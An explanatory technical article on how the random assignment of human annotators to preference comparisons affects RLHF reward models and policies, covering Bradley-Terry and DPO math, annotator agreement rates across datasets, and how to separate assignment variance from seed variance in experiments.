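# How much a fine-tuned model depends on which annotators labeled which items

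## How do annotators' judgments become a model, and where does chance enter?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of fine-tuning a language model on people's judgments of its answers. A developer hires people, shows each a prompt with two responses, and asks which is better. Training then makes the model more likely to write the kind of responses people picked. RLHF is one part of post-training, the work developers do on a model after it has learned to predict text. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) credits RLHF mainly with shaping style and capturing preferences that are hard to put into numbers.

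A dataset's annotator pool is the group of people who judge its comparisons. Each comparison, or item, consists of a prompt and two responses. In most datasets a single annotator judges each comparison. Chance largely decides which one, and another annotator might have picked the other response. The assignment is the record of who judged which comparison. It is an open question how different the finished model would be if the same comparisons had been assigned differently.

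### Five comparisons, three annotators

Suppose a developer has three annotators and five prompts, each with one short and one long response. Ana prefers long responses except for a unit conversion. Ben prefers short ones unless the question is about science. Chidi falls in between. Each of them would make the same choices on any day. The budget covers only five of the fifteen possible judgments. The table shows each person's preferences and two possible random assignments of annotators to prompts.

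| Prompt | Ana | Ben | Chidi | First assignment | Second assignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Why is the sky blue? | long | long | long | Ben: long | Ana: long |
| 2. How do I learn to swim? | long | short | long | Ana: long | Ben: short |
| 3. Is this email too blunt? | long | short | short | Ana: long | Chidi: short |
| 4. Plan a weekend in Rome | long | short | long | Chidi: long | Ben: short |
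| 5. How many kilometers are five miles? | short | short | short | Ben: short | Ana: short |

Under both assignments, Ana and Ben judge two comparisons each and Chidi judges one. But the long response wins four of the five comparisons in the first training set and only one in the second.

### The reward model

To learn from such votes, developers need a rule that connects votes to scores. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model. It assumes that every response has a score, its reward r, and that the chance of someone preferring response A to response B depends only on the difference between the two rewards:

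P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here σ is the logistic function, so equal rewards give a probability of 50% and a lead of 1.39 gives 80%. The formula has no term for the annotator, so Ana's and Ben's votes enter it as if one person had cast them all.

A reward model is a network that supplies these scores. Developers typically take a language model and add a small final layer that outputs a single number for a prompt and response. For each comparison the training loss is

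−log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

and training lowers its average over the dataset. When the chosen response already leads by 1.39 the loss is 0.22; when it trails by 1.39 the loss is 1.61.

The simplest reward model for the example gives every long response the reward w and every short one 0, so training adjusts only w. If the long response wins k of the five comparisons, the average loss is lowest where σ(w) = k/5. The first assignment gives w = ln 4, about 1.39, and the second gives −1.39. The two reward models have equally strong but opposite preferences about length, even though the prompts, responses, annotators and workloads are the same.

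These two assignments are extremes. Had all three annotators judged everything, the long response would have won 8 of 15 votes and w would be 0.13, close to indifference. The annotators agree on comparisons 1 and 5, so only the other three labels can change. If a separate random draw picks the annotator for each of those three, there are 27 equally likely outcomes. Four of them give the first training set and two give the second. In 16 of the 27, w is positive, and in the other 11 it is negative. Using only five comparisons exaggerates the problem. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) released 64,832 comparisons in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, and over that many, much of the luck in single votes should average out. Experiments are needed to measure how much remains in a large reward model.

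There is reason to expect that some does. A real reward model reads the text and can treat the Rome prompt differently from the email prompt. When a comparison has only one label, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows in the direction of that label, so no finite gap minimizes it. What limits the gap is that all comparisons share the same parameters and developers stop training early. Lambert reports that most developers make only one pass through the data, to avoid overfitting.

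### Two routes to a policy

The policy is the language model that people end up using. On the first route, reinforcement learning, the policy generates responses to prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm (usually PPO, proximal policy optimization) adjusts the policy so that its responses score higher. On its own, this would push the policy toward strange text that happens to score well. The objective therefore subtracts a penalty equal to β times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy's output probabilities have moved from those of the starting model.

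The best policy for this objective has a known form, which *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) takes as its starting point. The policy multiplies the starting model's probability of each response by e^(r/β) and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. If the starting model in the example writes short and long answers equally often and β is 1, the first assignment yields a policy that writes the long answer 80% of the time, and the second yields one that does so 20% of the time. A smaller β widens the split. Stiennon and colleagues used 0.05 in their two main runs. At that value, the best policy in the example favors long answers by about a trillion to one under the first assignment, and short answers by the same odds under the second. A real run may end far from its optimum, but optimization can clearly turn a modest preference in the reward model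 into a strong one in the policy.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), the second route, skips the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues solved the same formula for the reward: up to a constant that is equal for all responses to a prompt, r is β times the logarithm of the ratio between the policy's probability and the starting model's. In the Bradley-Terry formula the constant cancels, which leaves a loss on the policy itself:

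−log σ(β log[π(chosen)/π₀(chosen)] − β log[π(rejected)/π₀(rejected)])

Here π is the policy and π₀ is the starting model. Training raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, with more weight on comparisons that the policy currently ranks the wrong way round. If the policy in the example can learn only a general preference for long or short answers, DPO arrives at the same 80% and 20%. At that solution, the one vote for a short answer has a weight of 0.8 and each of the four votes for a long answer has a weight of 0.2. The single vote therefore balances the other four combined, and who happened to cast it matters more than its share of the data suggests.

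### One vote per comparison

The example's small budget is realistic. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors for OpenAI's InstructGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, and collected only one label for most comparisons to save money. Stiennon and colleagues also usually collected one label per comparison, to get as many comparisons as possible. Only 10–20% of each annotator's questions came from a shared pool that others also judged.

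Public datasets, too, usually have one annotator per item. *Whose Gold?* (2026) points out that in PRISM, a large collection of rated conversations, each conversation has one participant and no two people rate the same item. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) needed at least two judgments per item and had to discard most of one dataset to get them. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) draws on two exceptions: MultiPref, with four annotations for each of about 10,000 pairs, and HelpSteer2, with three to five annotators per pair. But the HelpSteer2 release that *Whose Gold?* examined contains only combined scores, without annotator identities. *ResponseRank* (2025) used just one of MultiPref's four annotations for each comparison, drawn at random, to imitate ordinary RLHF data.

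The largest developers' current practices are mostly unknown. As of 2026, Lambert knows of no open model whose makers have released both the full human preference data and the methods used to collect it. AI models now also supply many of the preference labels, though the companies don't disclose what proportion, and for some tasks a program can check which answer is correct. Only the labels that people supply involve assigning items to annotators.

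When one randomly chosen annotator labels a comparison, the label is A with probability p, where p is the share of the pool that would choose response A. If A is coded as 1 and B as 0, the label's expected value is p, but the dataset records only a 1 or a 0. Stiennon and colleagues give an example, picked for its difficulty, in which seven annotators compared two summaries of a post about wedding-dress shopping. Four chose one summary and three chose the other. If one of those seven had been picked at random to provide the label, it would have matched the minority's choice with probability 3/7, and the data would not have shown that opinion was closely divided. Most comparisons are less evenly split, but two annotators on these projects still disagreed on roughly a quarter of them.

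According to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), under idealized conditions, Bradley-Terry training on the votes of people who disagree ranks responses by their Borda score, which measures how well a response does on average against a randomly drawn alternative. A ranking learned from a finite set of single votes will vary by chance around this target. Coyne (2026) observes in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* that disagreement among annotators is noise if they stand in for the designers, but if they are evidence of what a community thinks, the split is part of what should be estimated. In both cases, a single vote is a poor measure of what the designers or the community think.

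One annotator's judgment can also determine many comparisons. To save time, Ouyang and colleagues had an annotator rank four to nine responses to a prompt, then split the ranking into 6 to 36 pairs. When they shuffled these pairs into the dataset as separate examples, the reward model overfitted within one pass, so they kept all the pairs from a prompt together. Giving a prompt to a different annotator could change dozens of labels at once. The number of independent judgments in the dataset is therefore closer to its 33,000 prompts than to its much larger number of comparisons.

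### The places where chance enters

Before anyone votes, chance affects which prompts users send and which responses the models produce. Stiennon and colleagues say they had no systematic plan for which policies to sample from and chose what seemed best at the time.

The next step is to hire a pool of annotators. Ouyang and colleagues screened their contractors with a test, and Stiennon and colleagues dismissed the weakest performers as the project went on. Chance still affects who is in the pool, because different people would have applied in another month. The assignment then determines which annotators see which comparisons. When an outside vendor supplies the labor, its staffing schedule probably influences the assignment more than any decision by the developer.

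A redraw repeats the random assignment of annotators to the same comparisons. It can use the same pool of annotators, as in the two assignments of Ana, Ben and Chidi, or a new pool, as if the developer had hired three other people. Using a new pool can change more, since it might include nobody like Ben.

The same person may also answer differently on another day. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that the typical PRISM annotator gave scores at least 15 points apart to more than half of the pairs of similar items they had rated. In PluriHarms, another dataset, the typical annotator did so for about a third. Part of these gaps may reflect real differences between the items, which were similar but not identical. Annotators' standards can also shift over months of work. Stiennon and colleagues checked for such drift by putting the same kind of comparison into most batches,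 and found little.

With only one vote from each annotator on an item, a person's wavering can't be separated from differences between people. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove this in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* for a model in which each annotator has a stable leaning and some randomness around it. A 50–50 split is equally compatible with a pool where everyone answers at random, one where half firmly prefer A and half firmly prefer B, and one where nobody has a preference but everyone has to choose. If annotators judge the same item twice, the lasting differences between them can be isolated by taking the rate at which two annotators disagree and subtracting the rate at which one annotator contradicts their own earlier answer. This matters for interpreting any redraw that collects fresh votes, because half the labels would also change in the pool that answers at random, where it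 makes no difference who judges what.

The remaining chance comes from the training runs. The reward model's new final layer starts from random weights, and the training data are shuffled. A number called the seed fixes these choices, so a run with the same seed, data and software should repeat them. Stiennon and colleagues found that both the initial weights and the data order affected their results. They trained each reward model with 3 to 10 seeds and kept the one that did best on validation data. During reinforcement learning, the policy also samples the responses it learns from, so two runs with the same reward model train on different text. DPO on a fixed dataset does not involve this sampling.

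Lambert recommends running several seeds for any final model, since a developer can keep the model from a lucky seed. Redrawing which annotators label which items requires new votes, which cost about as much as the first ones. Developers therefore rarely see how much models vary between assignments, although they routinely see the variation between seeds.

Assignment variance is the part of the variation between runs that comes from redrawing the assignment. In the example, it accounts for the whole difference between 1.39 and −1.39, because the best w has an exact solution that doesn't depend on a seed. In practice, a developer who collected new votes and trained again with a new seed would see the effects of both, and could not tell from those two models how much of the difference was due to the annotators.

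## How often would another annotator have chosen differently?

Reassigning a comparison to another annotator changes its label if the two annotators disagree. The agreement rate, meaning the share of comparisons on which two randomly chosen annotators give the same label, therefore determines how many labels would change. Stiennon and colleagues found that their annotators agreed with each other 72% of the time in the training data. If every comparison had gone to someone else, about 28% of the labels would have been different, or some 18,000 in the dataset they released.

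### From agreement rates to changed labels

Take one comparison on which a share p of the pool prefers response A. Two random annotators differ if one picks A and the other picks B, in either order, so the probability is

p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p)

The chance that another annotator would have chosen differently is zero when everyone agrees, 32% when the pool splits 80–20, and 50% when it splits evenly. Its average over all comparisons is one minus the agreement rate.

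Very different datasets can have the same average disagreement. It would be 28% if annotators split 83–17 on every comparison, and also if they were unanimous on 44% of comparisons and evenly divided on the other 56%. In the first dataset, every comparison has a clear majority, and a single vote goes against it 17% of the time. In the second, more than half of the comparisons have no majority, so a single vote on them is equally likely to go either way.

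If annotators choose independently, the number of changed labels hardly varies between redraws, though chance decides which labels change. With 10,000 comparisons, the number would fall within about 90 of 2,800 in 19 redraws out of 20. In the 83–17 dataset, on average about 1,400 labels move from the majority's choice to the minority's and about 1,400 move the other way, so a redraw makes the data neither better nor worse on average.

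Redrawing annotators from the same pool changes slightly fewer labels, because some comparisons go back to the same person. In a pool of 40, this happens for about one comparison in 40, which lowers the share of changed labels from 28% to 27.3% if that person repeats the earlier choice.

The difficulty of the comparisons matters more. In a study by Stiennon and colleagues, the least proficient annotators agreed with the researchers on about 65% of the hardest pairs, in which both summaries were sampled from the same policy. The most proficient annotators agreed with the researchers on about 85% of the easiest pairs. These figures exclude comparisons on which the annotator or the researcher was indifferent.

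### Agreement in newer datasets

Agreement varies widely with the task. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), people judging which of two arguments was more persuasive agreed little more often than the 50% expected from guessing. Agreement also depends on which pairs a developer selects. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), Lv, Zhou and colleagues had experts choose between AI-written research reports. They kept only the two best reports for each question, because pairs with an obvious winner are less useful for training. Selecting hard pairs probably makes disagreement more common.

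Other projects allowed more than two labels. Annotators in *TaP* (2025) could declare a tie. *SocialArena* (2026) and *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026) each used four labels and three annotators, and reported how often all three agreed. In *SocialArena*, all three agreed on 39.2% of items and exactly two agreed on 52.5%. When exactly two agree, only one of the three possible pairs of annotators matches, so the pairwise agreement rate is 39.2 + 52.5/3, or about 57%.

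| Source | What annotators judged | Labels | Agreement rate | Changed labels per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *TaP* | Responses from two language models | A, B, tie | almost 80% | about 2,000 |
| *Cognitive Pairwise Training* | Pairs, using explicit criteria | two winners, two kinds of tie | 78% | 2,200 |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Summaries | A or B, with confidence | 72% | 2,800 |
| *SocialArena* | Responses in a test of social intelligence | four labels | 57% | 4,300 |
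| *STATe-of-Thoughts* | Persuasiveness of arguments | A or B | 56% | 4,400 |
| *Whose Gold?* | MultiPref responses, two experts each | A, B, tie | 49.9% | 5,000 |

The tie option explains part of the low figure for MultiPref. With three labels there are more ways to differ, and a change from A to a tie counts as much as a change from A to B. *Whose Gold?* compares the majority of two experts with the majority of two crowd workers on all 10,461 MultiPref comparisons, and the result depends heavily on how ties are treated. If a split within either pair counts as a tie, the experts and the crowd name opposite winners on 2.5% of comparisons. If A wins whenever at least one member of a pair chose it, they do so on 29.8%. Ties also complicate training, because the Bradley-Terry loss requires a winner. If a developer discards ties, a redraw changes which comparisons are in the training set as well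 as which response wins each one.

*Diverging Preferences* instead counts the pairs on which annotators preferred different responses, leaving out those where everyone reported a tie or only a slight preference. It finds diverging preferences in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. These percentages don't measure how often another annotator would have changed the label, because a pair counts even if only one of four annotators dissents, and two of those four drawn at random would differ only half the time.

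The same paper reports weighted kappas of 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 0 meaning chance-level agreement and 1 meaning perfect agreement. The weighted version penalizes large differences more than small ones. The HelpSteer2 preferences are indirect, since annotators scored each response separately from 1 to 5 and the researchers took the difference. HelpSteer2's original release also left out the samples with high disagreement, so estimating agreement from a public dataset requires knowing what its makers removed.

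### Carelessness and changes of mind

Some disagreement comes from carelessness. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared chatbot answers written with and without access to their personal details. The researchers discarded 151 of the 972 judgments because of incomplete pairs, failed attention checks or other abnormal behavior.

But careful people disagree too. The 56% agreement on persuasive arguments comes from participants who had passed both attention checks. Stiennon and colleagues wrote the instructions for their task, yet they agreed on only 73% of comparisons, about as often as their annotators did. Agreement rose to about 95% on comparisons they had discussed, perhaps because discussion exposed oversights or because one researcher persuaded another. Leaving out the annotators with lower agreement did not make the reward model more accurate.

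People also change their own judgments. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten participants judged the same pairs again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 51 of 75 cases, or 68%. The rate was 74% when they had first called one response much better, and 59% when they had called it slightly better. On these numbers, people disagreed with themselves at least as often as Stiennon's annotators disagreed with each other. But the tasks were different, and with 75 judgments from ten people, the margin of error is more than ten percentage points.

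Judgments can be steadier than this. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated the similarity of two responses on a five-point scale. When they saw a pair again after a long delay and in reverse order, every new rating was within one point of the old one. Yet different annotators agreed only modestly about overall similarity, with a reliability of 0.37, where 1 is perfect. These results suggest stable differences between people, although the annotators were rating similarity rather than preference.

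In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, Shvets (2026) had one expert divide three Sumerian myths into segments and label the function of each. The expert did this three times, at intervals of five weeks to ten months. The segments stayed much the same, but agreement between the labels from different attempts was low (kappa 0.17 to 0.29), even though the expert had devised the categories. One reader's labels on an interpretive task are little evidence about preference data, but they show that unfamiliarity with the categories is not the only reason such labels change.

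*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) draws on survey research from the 1960s onward to explain why someone might answer the same question differently. That research found that people often answer questions on which they have no opinion. Researchers call these answers non-attitudes. In other cases, people form a preference on the spot, and it depends on what they happen to notice.

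Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in PRISM in which one person scored identical answers to the same prompt at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One annotator rated the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. The researchers classified 25 of the cases as non-attitudes and 14 as preferences formed on the spot. This classification depends on their judgment of which preferences are plausible. They selected only inconsistent cases, so these counts can't be used to estimate how common non-attitudes are in the whole dataset.

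In the same paper, Ghafouri and colleagues found that filtering out inconsistent annotators flips the majority harm label for 18.6% of prompts. The prompts come from PluriHarms, whose annotators rated harmfulness from 0 to 100. For each prompt, the researchers repeatedly drew five annotators and took the majority view on whether the harm exceeded 50. They then did the same with only the more consistent half of the annotators. The 18.6% is therefore the share of prompts whose five-person majority changed, not the share of individual labels that changed.

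It is unclear how the 18.6% figure follows from the counts in the paper's appendix, which lists 17 prompts that flip when only the consistent half votes and 11 that flip when only the inconsistent half votes. The measure of inconsistency is also debatable. It compares how much a person's ratings vary within a theme, such as self-harm, with how much they vary over randomly chosen prompts. Someone who carefully separates mild from severe prompts on one theme would therefore get a worse consistency score than someone who rates them all alike. The consistent half also rated prompts about 13 points more harmful on average, so the filter may flip labels by removing lenient people as well as unreliable answers.

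### Unclear tasks and lasting differences

Annotators can be attentive and consistent and still understand the task differently. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who feels tired and has trouble concentrating. A good response should be accurate, refer the user to an expert and avoid causing anxiety. When these principles conflict, instructions that endorse all three don't determine which response is better, so the annotator decides. Buyl and colleagues conclude that two safety datasets, hh-rlhf and PKU-SafeRLHF, leave annotators too much discretion, and that annotators often use it arbitrarily.

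*Diverging Preferences* examined samples of disagreements from MultiPref and HelpSteer2 to find their causes. It attributed about a fifth to prompts with more than one valid interpretation. Differences in length played a part in 38% of the MultiPref cases and 44% of the HelpSteer2 cases, formatting in 20% and 32%, and aesthetic taste in 14% and 22%. A disagreement could have several causes. The researchers agreed only moderately on which causes applied, with kappas just under 0.6, so these percentages are rough.

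Better instructions probably help. Of the two projects with four labels, the one with explicit criteria had 78% agreement and *SocialArena* had 57%, although the difference between the tasks may explain much of that gap. But detailed instructions do not guarantee agreement. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 chatbot responses to mental-health prompts on eight five-point scales. They had a written description of every score and attended a 90-minute session in which they practiced and discussed their differences.

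Even so, the reliability of a single psychiatrist's ratings was only 0.269 when pooled over the eight scales. This intraclass correlation means that about 27% of the variance in ratings came from differences between the responses, and the rest from disagreement between psychiatrists and measurement error. Averaging the ratings of all three psychiatrists raised the reliability to 0.525. The psychiatrists disagreed more on responses about suicide and self-harm than on those about attention disorders.

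Much of this disagreement followed a pattern. On a scale measuring how clearly a response acknowledged the limits of AI, one psychiatrist gave 92% of the responses a 2, including 163 of the 170 that a colleague gave a 4. Interviews showed that they differed because the stricter psychiatrist wanted an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI, while the colleague was satisfied if the response recommended professional help. More generally, one of the three psychiatrists put avoiding harm first, another cared most about whether the user would go on to seek help, and the third emphasized cultural context.

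Part of the disagreement would disappear if the psychiatrists compared responses instead of scoring them, because a strict grader who takes one point off every response would still pick the same winners. Psychiatrists with different principles could still choose differently, for example when one response includes the reminder and the other is warmer. The reliability of 0.269 therefore can't be converted directly into a number of changed labels.

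Annotators also differ in how often they declare a comparison a tie. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of expert aesthetic judgments, individual annotators declared ties in 0% to 25.7% of their comparisons. Those who declared more ties tended to agree less with the consensus.

Differences between groups are harder to establish. On 2,885 MultiPref comparisons, the two experts agreed with each other and so did the two crowd workers. *Whose Gold?* reports that the two groups chose opposite winners on 9.2% of these. Chance alone could produce a similar figure even if both groups had identical tastes. If every comparison split 83–17 in both groups, two unanimous pairs would still choose opposite winners about 7.5% of the time.

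None of the preference studies above measured both how often annotators disagree with each other and how often they contradict themselves on the same comparisons, so the share of disagreement due to lasting differences between annotators is unknown. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* couldn't measure both, because each participant judged answers to their own questions.

### Which disagreements average out?

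The cause matters because independent slips and lasting tastes behave differently as a dataset grows. Suppose 40 annotators each judge 250 comparisons between a long and a short response, and a developer counts how often the long one wins. Let τ be the standard deviation of the annotators' tastes, that is, of each person's chance of choosing the long response. Let s² be the variance of a single vote around its annotator's taste. With J annotators who share N votes equally, and a new pool for each redraw, the variance of the long response's share of wins is

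τ²/J + s²/N

If every vote is an independent coin toss, τ is zero and the share of wins has a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points. If people's tastes have a standard deviation of 10 points, they add a component of 10/√40, or 1.6 points. Collecting a hundred times as many comparisons from 40 people would reduce the 0.5 to 0.05 but leave the 1.6 unchanged. Only more annotators would reduce it. (The design effect is the factor by which this repetition of personal tastes inflates the variance.)

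Independent mistakes still shrink the difference between the rewards the model assigns to two responses. If annotators accidentally pick the wrong response 10% of the time, an 80–20 split becomes 74–26, and the reward gap that best fits the votes falls from 1.39 to 1.05. The expected reduction is the same however annotators are assigned to items.

A redraw within the same pool changes which items each person judges. If the same 40 people again judge 250 comparisons each, their average taste is unchanged, so a general liking for long answers has little effect on the difference between the two assignments. But if one of the psychiatrists happened to judge most of the medical prompts, that person's view of disclaimers could shape the model's medical answers, and a redraw might give those prompts to a colleague with the opposite view. Distributing work in batches by topic would make it more likely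 that one person judges most of the prompts on a topic.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that annotators under sustained strain, such as from reading about violence or abuse, may come to prefer responses that offer immediate comfort. The effects of such temporary states average out, as slips do, if they are independent and vary around a stable preference, but not if they persist and push in one direction. For example, if strain affects 20% of the votes and raises the chance of choosing the comforting response by 15 percentage points, an even split becomes 53–47 in favor of that response, however many votes the developer collects.

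This is a hypothesis and a plan for testing it. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present no direct evidence from preference annotators, and most of what is known about strain comes from content moderation and safety labeling. If a whole team worked under the same strain, reassigning items among its members would not expose the problem, because the labels would shift in the same way under every assignment. The developer would have to compare the team's labels with those of people working under other conditions.

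## How can the effect of the assignment be separated from other randomness?

A developer has to vary the assignment and the seed separately, keeping everything else the same, to find out how much of the difference between two reward models comes from each.

### Splitting the variance

Let Y be one measurement of a finished reward model, such as its accuracy on a fixed test set or the gap between its rewards for two particular responses. (A single reward won't do, because adding a constant to every reward changes nothing in the Bradley-Terry formula.) If each run uses the same comparisons with a random assignment and an independent random seed, the law of total variance gives

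Var(Y) = Var(E[Y | assignment]) + E[Var(Y | assignment)]

E[Y | assignment] is the average result over all seeds for one assignment. The first term is the variance of these averages between assignments, which is the assignment variance. The second term is the variance between seeds when the labels stay the same, averaged over assignments. It has two parts, so the whole can also be written as

Var(Y) = V_A + V_S + V_AS

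V_A is the assignment variance. V_S comes from seeds that give good or bad results whatever the labels are. V_AS, the interaction, comes from seeds whose effect depends on the labels. In the example with Ana, Ben and Chidi, a data order that puts the email question last might matter only when Ana has judged it, because only Ana prefers the long response to that question.

The effect of the assignment can be isolated only if every run uses the same comparisons. In *ResponseRank*, each run draws one of MultiPref's four annotations per comparison and also makes a new training/test split. That is a sensible way to compare training methods, but the spread between runs reflects both the choice of annotators and the choice of comparisons. The test labels also have to stay the same, because changing them would change the measured accuracy even if the model did not change.

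### A grid of assignments and seeds

The developer can measure all three parts with a crossed grid of training runs. They collect labels under several assignments, pick several seeds, and train a model for every combination of assignment and seed. The table shows invented accuracies, in percent, for three assignments and three seeds.

| | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First assignment | 70 | 69 | 71 | 70 |
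| Second assignment | 71 | 73 | 72 | 72 |
| Third assignment | 72 | 74 | 76 | 74 |
| Mean | 71 | 72 | 73 | 72 |

The means of the three assignments are 70, 72 and 74, and their variance is 4. This variance overstates V_A, because an average over only three seeds still contains some random variation. To estimate that variation, the developer predicts each result by adding its row mean and column mean and subtracting the overall mean. For the first cell, the prediction is 70 + 71 − 72 = 69, which is one point below the actual 70. The squares of the nine errors add up to 6. Dividing this sum by (3 − 1) × (3 − 1) = 4 gives a residual variance of 1.5.

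The variance of an average of three results includes a third of that, or 0.5, so the estimate of V_A is 4 − 0.5 = 3.5. The same calculation for the seeds gives V_S = 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The assignment therefore accounts for 3.5 of a total variance of 5.5, or 64%.

With one run per combination, the residual of 1.5 includes the interaction and anything else that varies, such as small differences in arithmetic between two runs with the same seed. Running some combinations twice would separate the interaction from this other variation. *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* (2026), a study of automated essay scoring, has the same limitation because it analyzes 14,400 scores, one for each combination of conditions, and treats the highest-order interaction as error. An estimated component can also be negative if the row means happen to lie close together. The essay study follows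 the usual practice of setting negative estimates to zero, which makes estimates of small components slightly too large on average.

A developer who cares only about the assignment still needs more than one seed, because the assignment's effect can depend on the seed. In the invented grid, the standard deviation between assignments is 1.0 under seed 1 and 2.6 under seeds 2 and 3. *On Sensitivity of Learning with Limited Labelled Data* (Pecher, Srba and Bielikova, 2024) traces several contradictory findings to experiments that ignored such interactions. For example, language models were not consistently sensitive to the order of the examples in a prompt once experiments accounted for other sources of chance, although researchers had believed they were.

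To study one source of randomness, Pecher and colleagues vary it in 10 ways and repeat this under 100 random settings of the others, which takes 1,000 runs per fine-tuned text classifier. Their "label selection" source is about which examples have labels, not who provided them. Their measure averages the spread that a source causes while the others stay fixed, so unlike the assignment variance, it also includes the interaction. In the invented grid, the average variance between assignments at a fixed seed is 5, which is V_A plus the residual.

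Once a developer has rough estimates of the components, they can be used to plan a larger experiment. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) recommends a small pilot for this purpose. It estimates the components by restricted maximum likelihood, a method that also copes with incomplete grids. For D assignments and K seeds, the variance of the overall mean is

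V_A/D + V_S/K + V_AS/(D × K)

If the residual in the invented grid is all interaction, the variance is 3.7 with one assignment and ten seeds, but 1.0 with ten assignments and one shared seed. Adding seeds does not reduce the variance that comes from having only one set of labels.

The number of assignments also limits how precisely the experiment can measure V_A. With three assignments, the 95% confidence interval for the standard deviation runs from about half to more than six times the estimate, even if the developer has averaged away all the seed noise and the results follow a normal distribution. With ten assignments, it runs from 0.7 to 1.8 times the estimate, but the developer needs ten sets of votes. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng et al., 2025) puts the cost of one human-annotated pair at $0.10 to $0.70. At those prices, ten sets of votes on 10,000 comparisons would cost $10,000 to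 $70,000.

A cheaper way is to take a dataset with several votes per comparison and randomly draw one vote for each comparison in each run. With four votes, two draws pick the same vote a quarter of the time, so the variance of a label between draws is, on average, three-quarters of what it would be with fresh annotators. In a simple model the developer can correct for this by multiplying the variance by 4/3, but the correction may fail in a complicated one. Reusing a small stock of data can also hide more of the variation than this. In *Teach it to stop, not just to click*, Sahu and Pandey (2026) crossed three batches of training data with eight seeds for an agent that operates a computer. They found that subsampling a single batch halved the spread they measured in their hardest case.

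Fresh votes also add variance because people sometimes change their minds. To remove it, a developer can ask the original annotators to judge the same comparisons again, train on their second answers, and subtract the resulting variance from the variance between redraws.

### How large should the effect be?

For a linear reward model, a short calculation gives the size of the assignment's effect. The model's Bradley-Terry loss normally has a single minimum, so the seed makes no difference if training runs long enough.

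Suppose the model gives a reward of w to responses that have some feature, such as bullet points, and 0 to the rest. In n comparisons, exactly one of the two responses has the feature. Let y be 1 when the annotator picks that response and 0 otherwise, and let p be the share of the pool that would pick it. The correct w then satisfies σ(w) = p.

As in the five-comparison example, the loss is lowest when the predicted number of wins, n × σ(ŵ), equals the actual number, where ŵ is the estimated weight. Near the correct value, a small change in the weight changes σ(w) by p(1 − p) times as much. The error in the weight is therefore about

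ŵ − w ≈ (sum of y − np) / (n × p(1 − p))

A single vote has variance p(1 − p), so the sum of n independent votes has variance n × p(1 − p). Dividing by the square of the denominator gives

Var(ŵ) ≈ 1 / (n × p(1 − p))

If p(1 − p) = 0.2, the split is about 72–28 and the weight w, the logarithm of the odds, is 0.96 logits. If the feature matters in 10,000 comparisons, the weight has a standard deviation of 0.022 logits, and a change of that size moves the predicted share of wins by less than half a percentage point. If the feature matters in only 200 comparisons, the standard deviation is 0.16 logits, or about three percentage points.

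The effect of the assignment is concentrated in rare topics. A dataset of 10,000 comparisons can be enough to estimate a general preference for bullet points quite precisely, while the right tone for a question about a dying parent may depend on 200 votes. The model's overall accuracy would barely reflect a change on that topic, because it makes up only 2% of a test set with the same mix of prompts. An experiment should therefore also record reward gaps on individual topics.

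In real data, annotators split differently from one comparison to another, which makes the effect smaller. The denominator depends on the probabilities that the model predicts, but the votes vary only as much as annotators disagree on each comparison. If they were unanimous on every comparison, redrawing the annotators would change nothing, even if the feature won only 72% of the time. The usual standard error would still be 0.022, because it also includes the randomness in which comparisons are in the dataset. The average of p(1 − p) over comparisons is half the rate at which two annotators disagree. At the 28% disagreement that Stiennon and colleagues found, this average is 0.14, and the standard deviation due to redrawing falls from 0.022 to 0.019.

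Overlap between features makes their weights vary more. Long answers often have bullet points, so it may be hard to tell from the data which of the two people like. If the other features explain three-quarters of the variation in one feature, the standard deviation of its weight doubles. Early stopping and penalties on large weights reduce the variance, but they also pull the weights toward zero. A neural network shares its parameters between topics, so training on common topics may make its scores on rare ones vary less. The linear model's numbers are therefore a guide to where the effect should be largest, but only a rough estimate of its size in a real reward model.

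### New annotators, or the same ones reshuffled

The calculation so far treats all votes as independent, which ignores annotators' lasting tastes. Let ρ be the correlation between two votes by one annotator, after allowing for the comparisons themselves. If each annotator casts m votes, the sum of one person's votes has variance

m × p(1 − p) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

since each of the m votes is correlated with the m − 1 others. The factor in brackets is the design effect. When a redraw uses a new pool, it multiplies the variance of the estimated weight.

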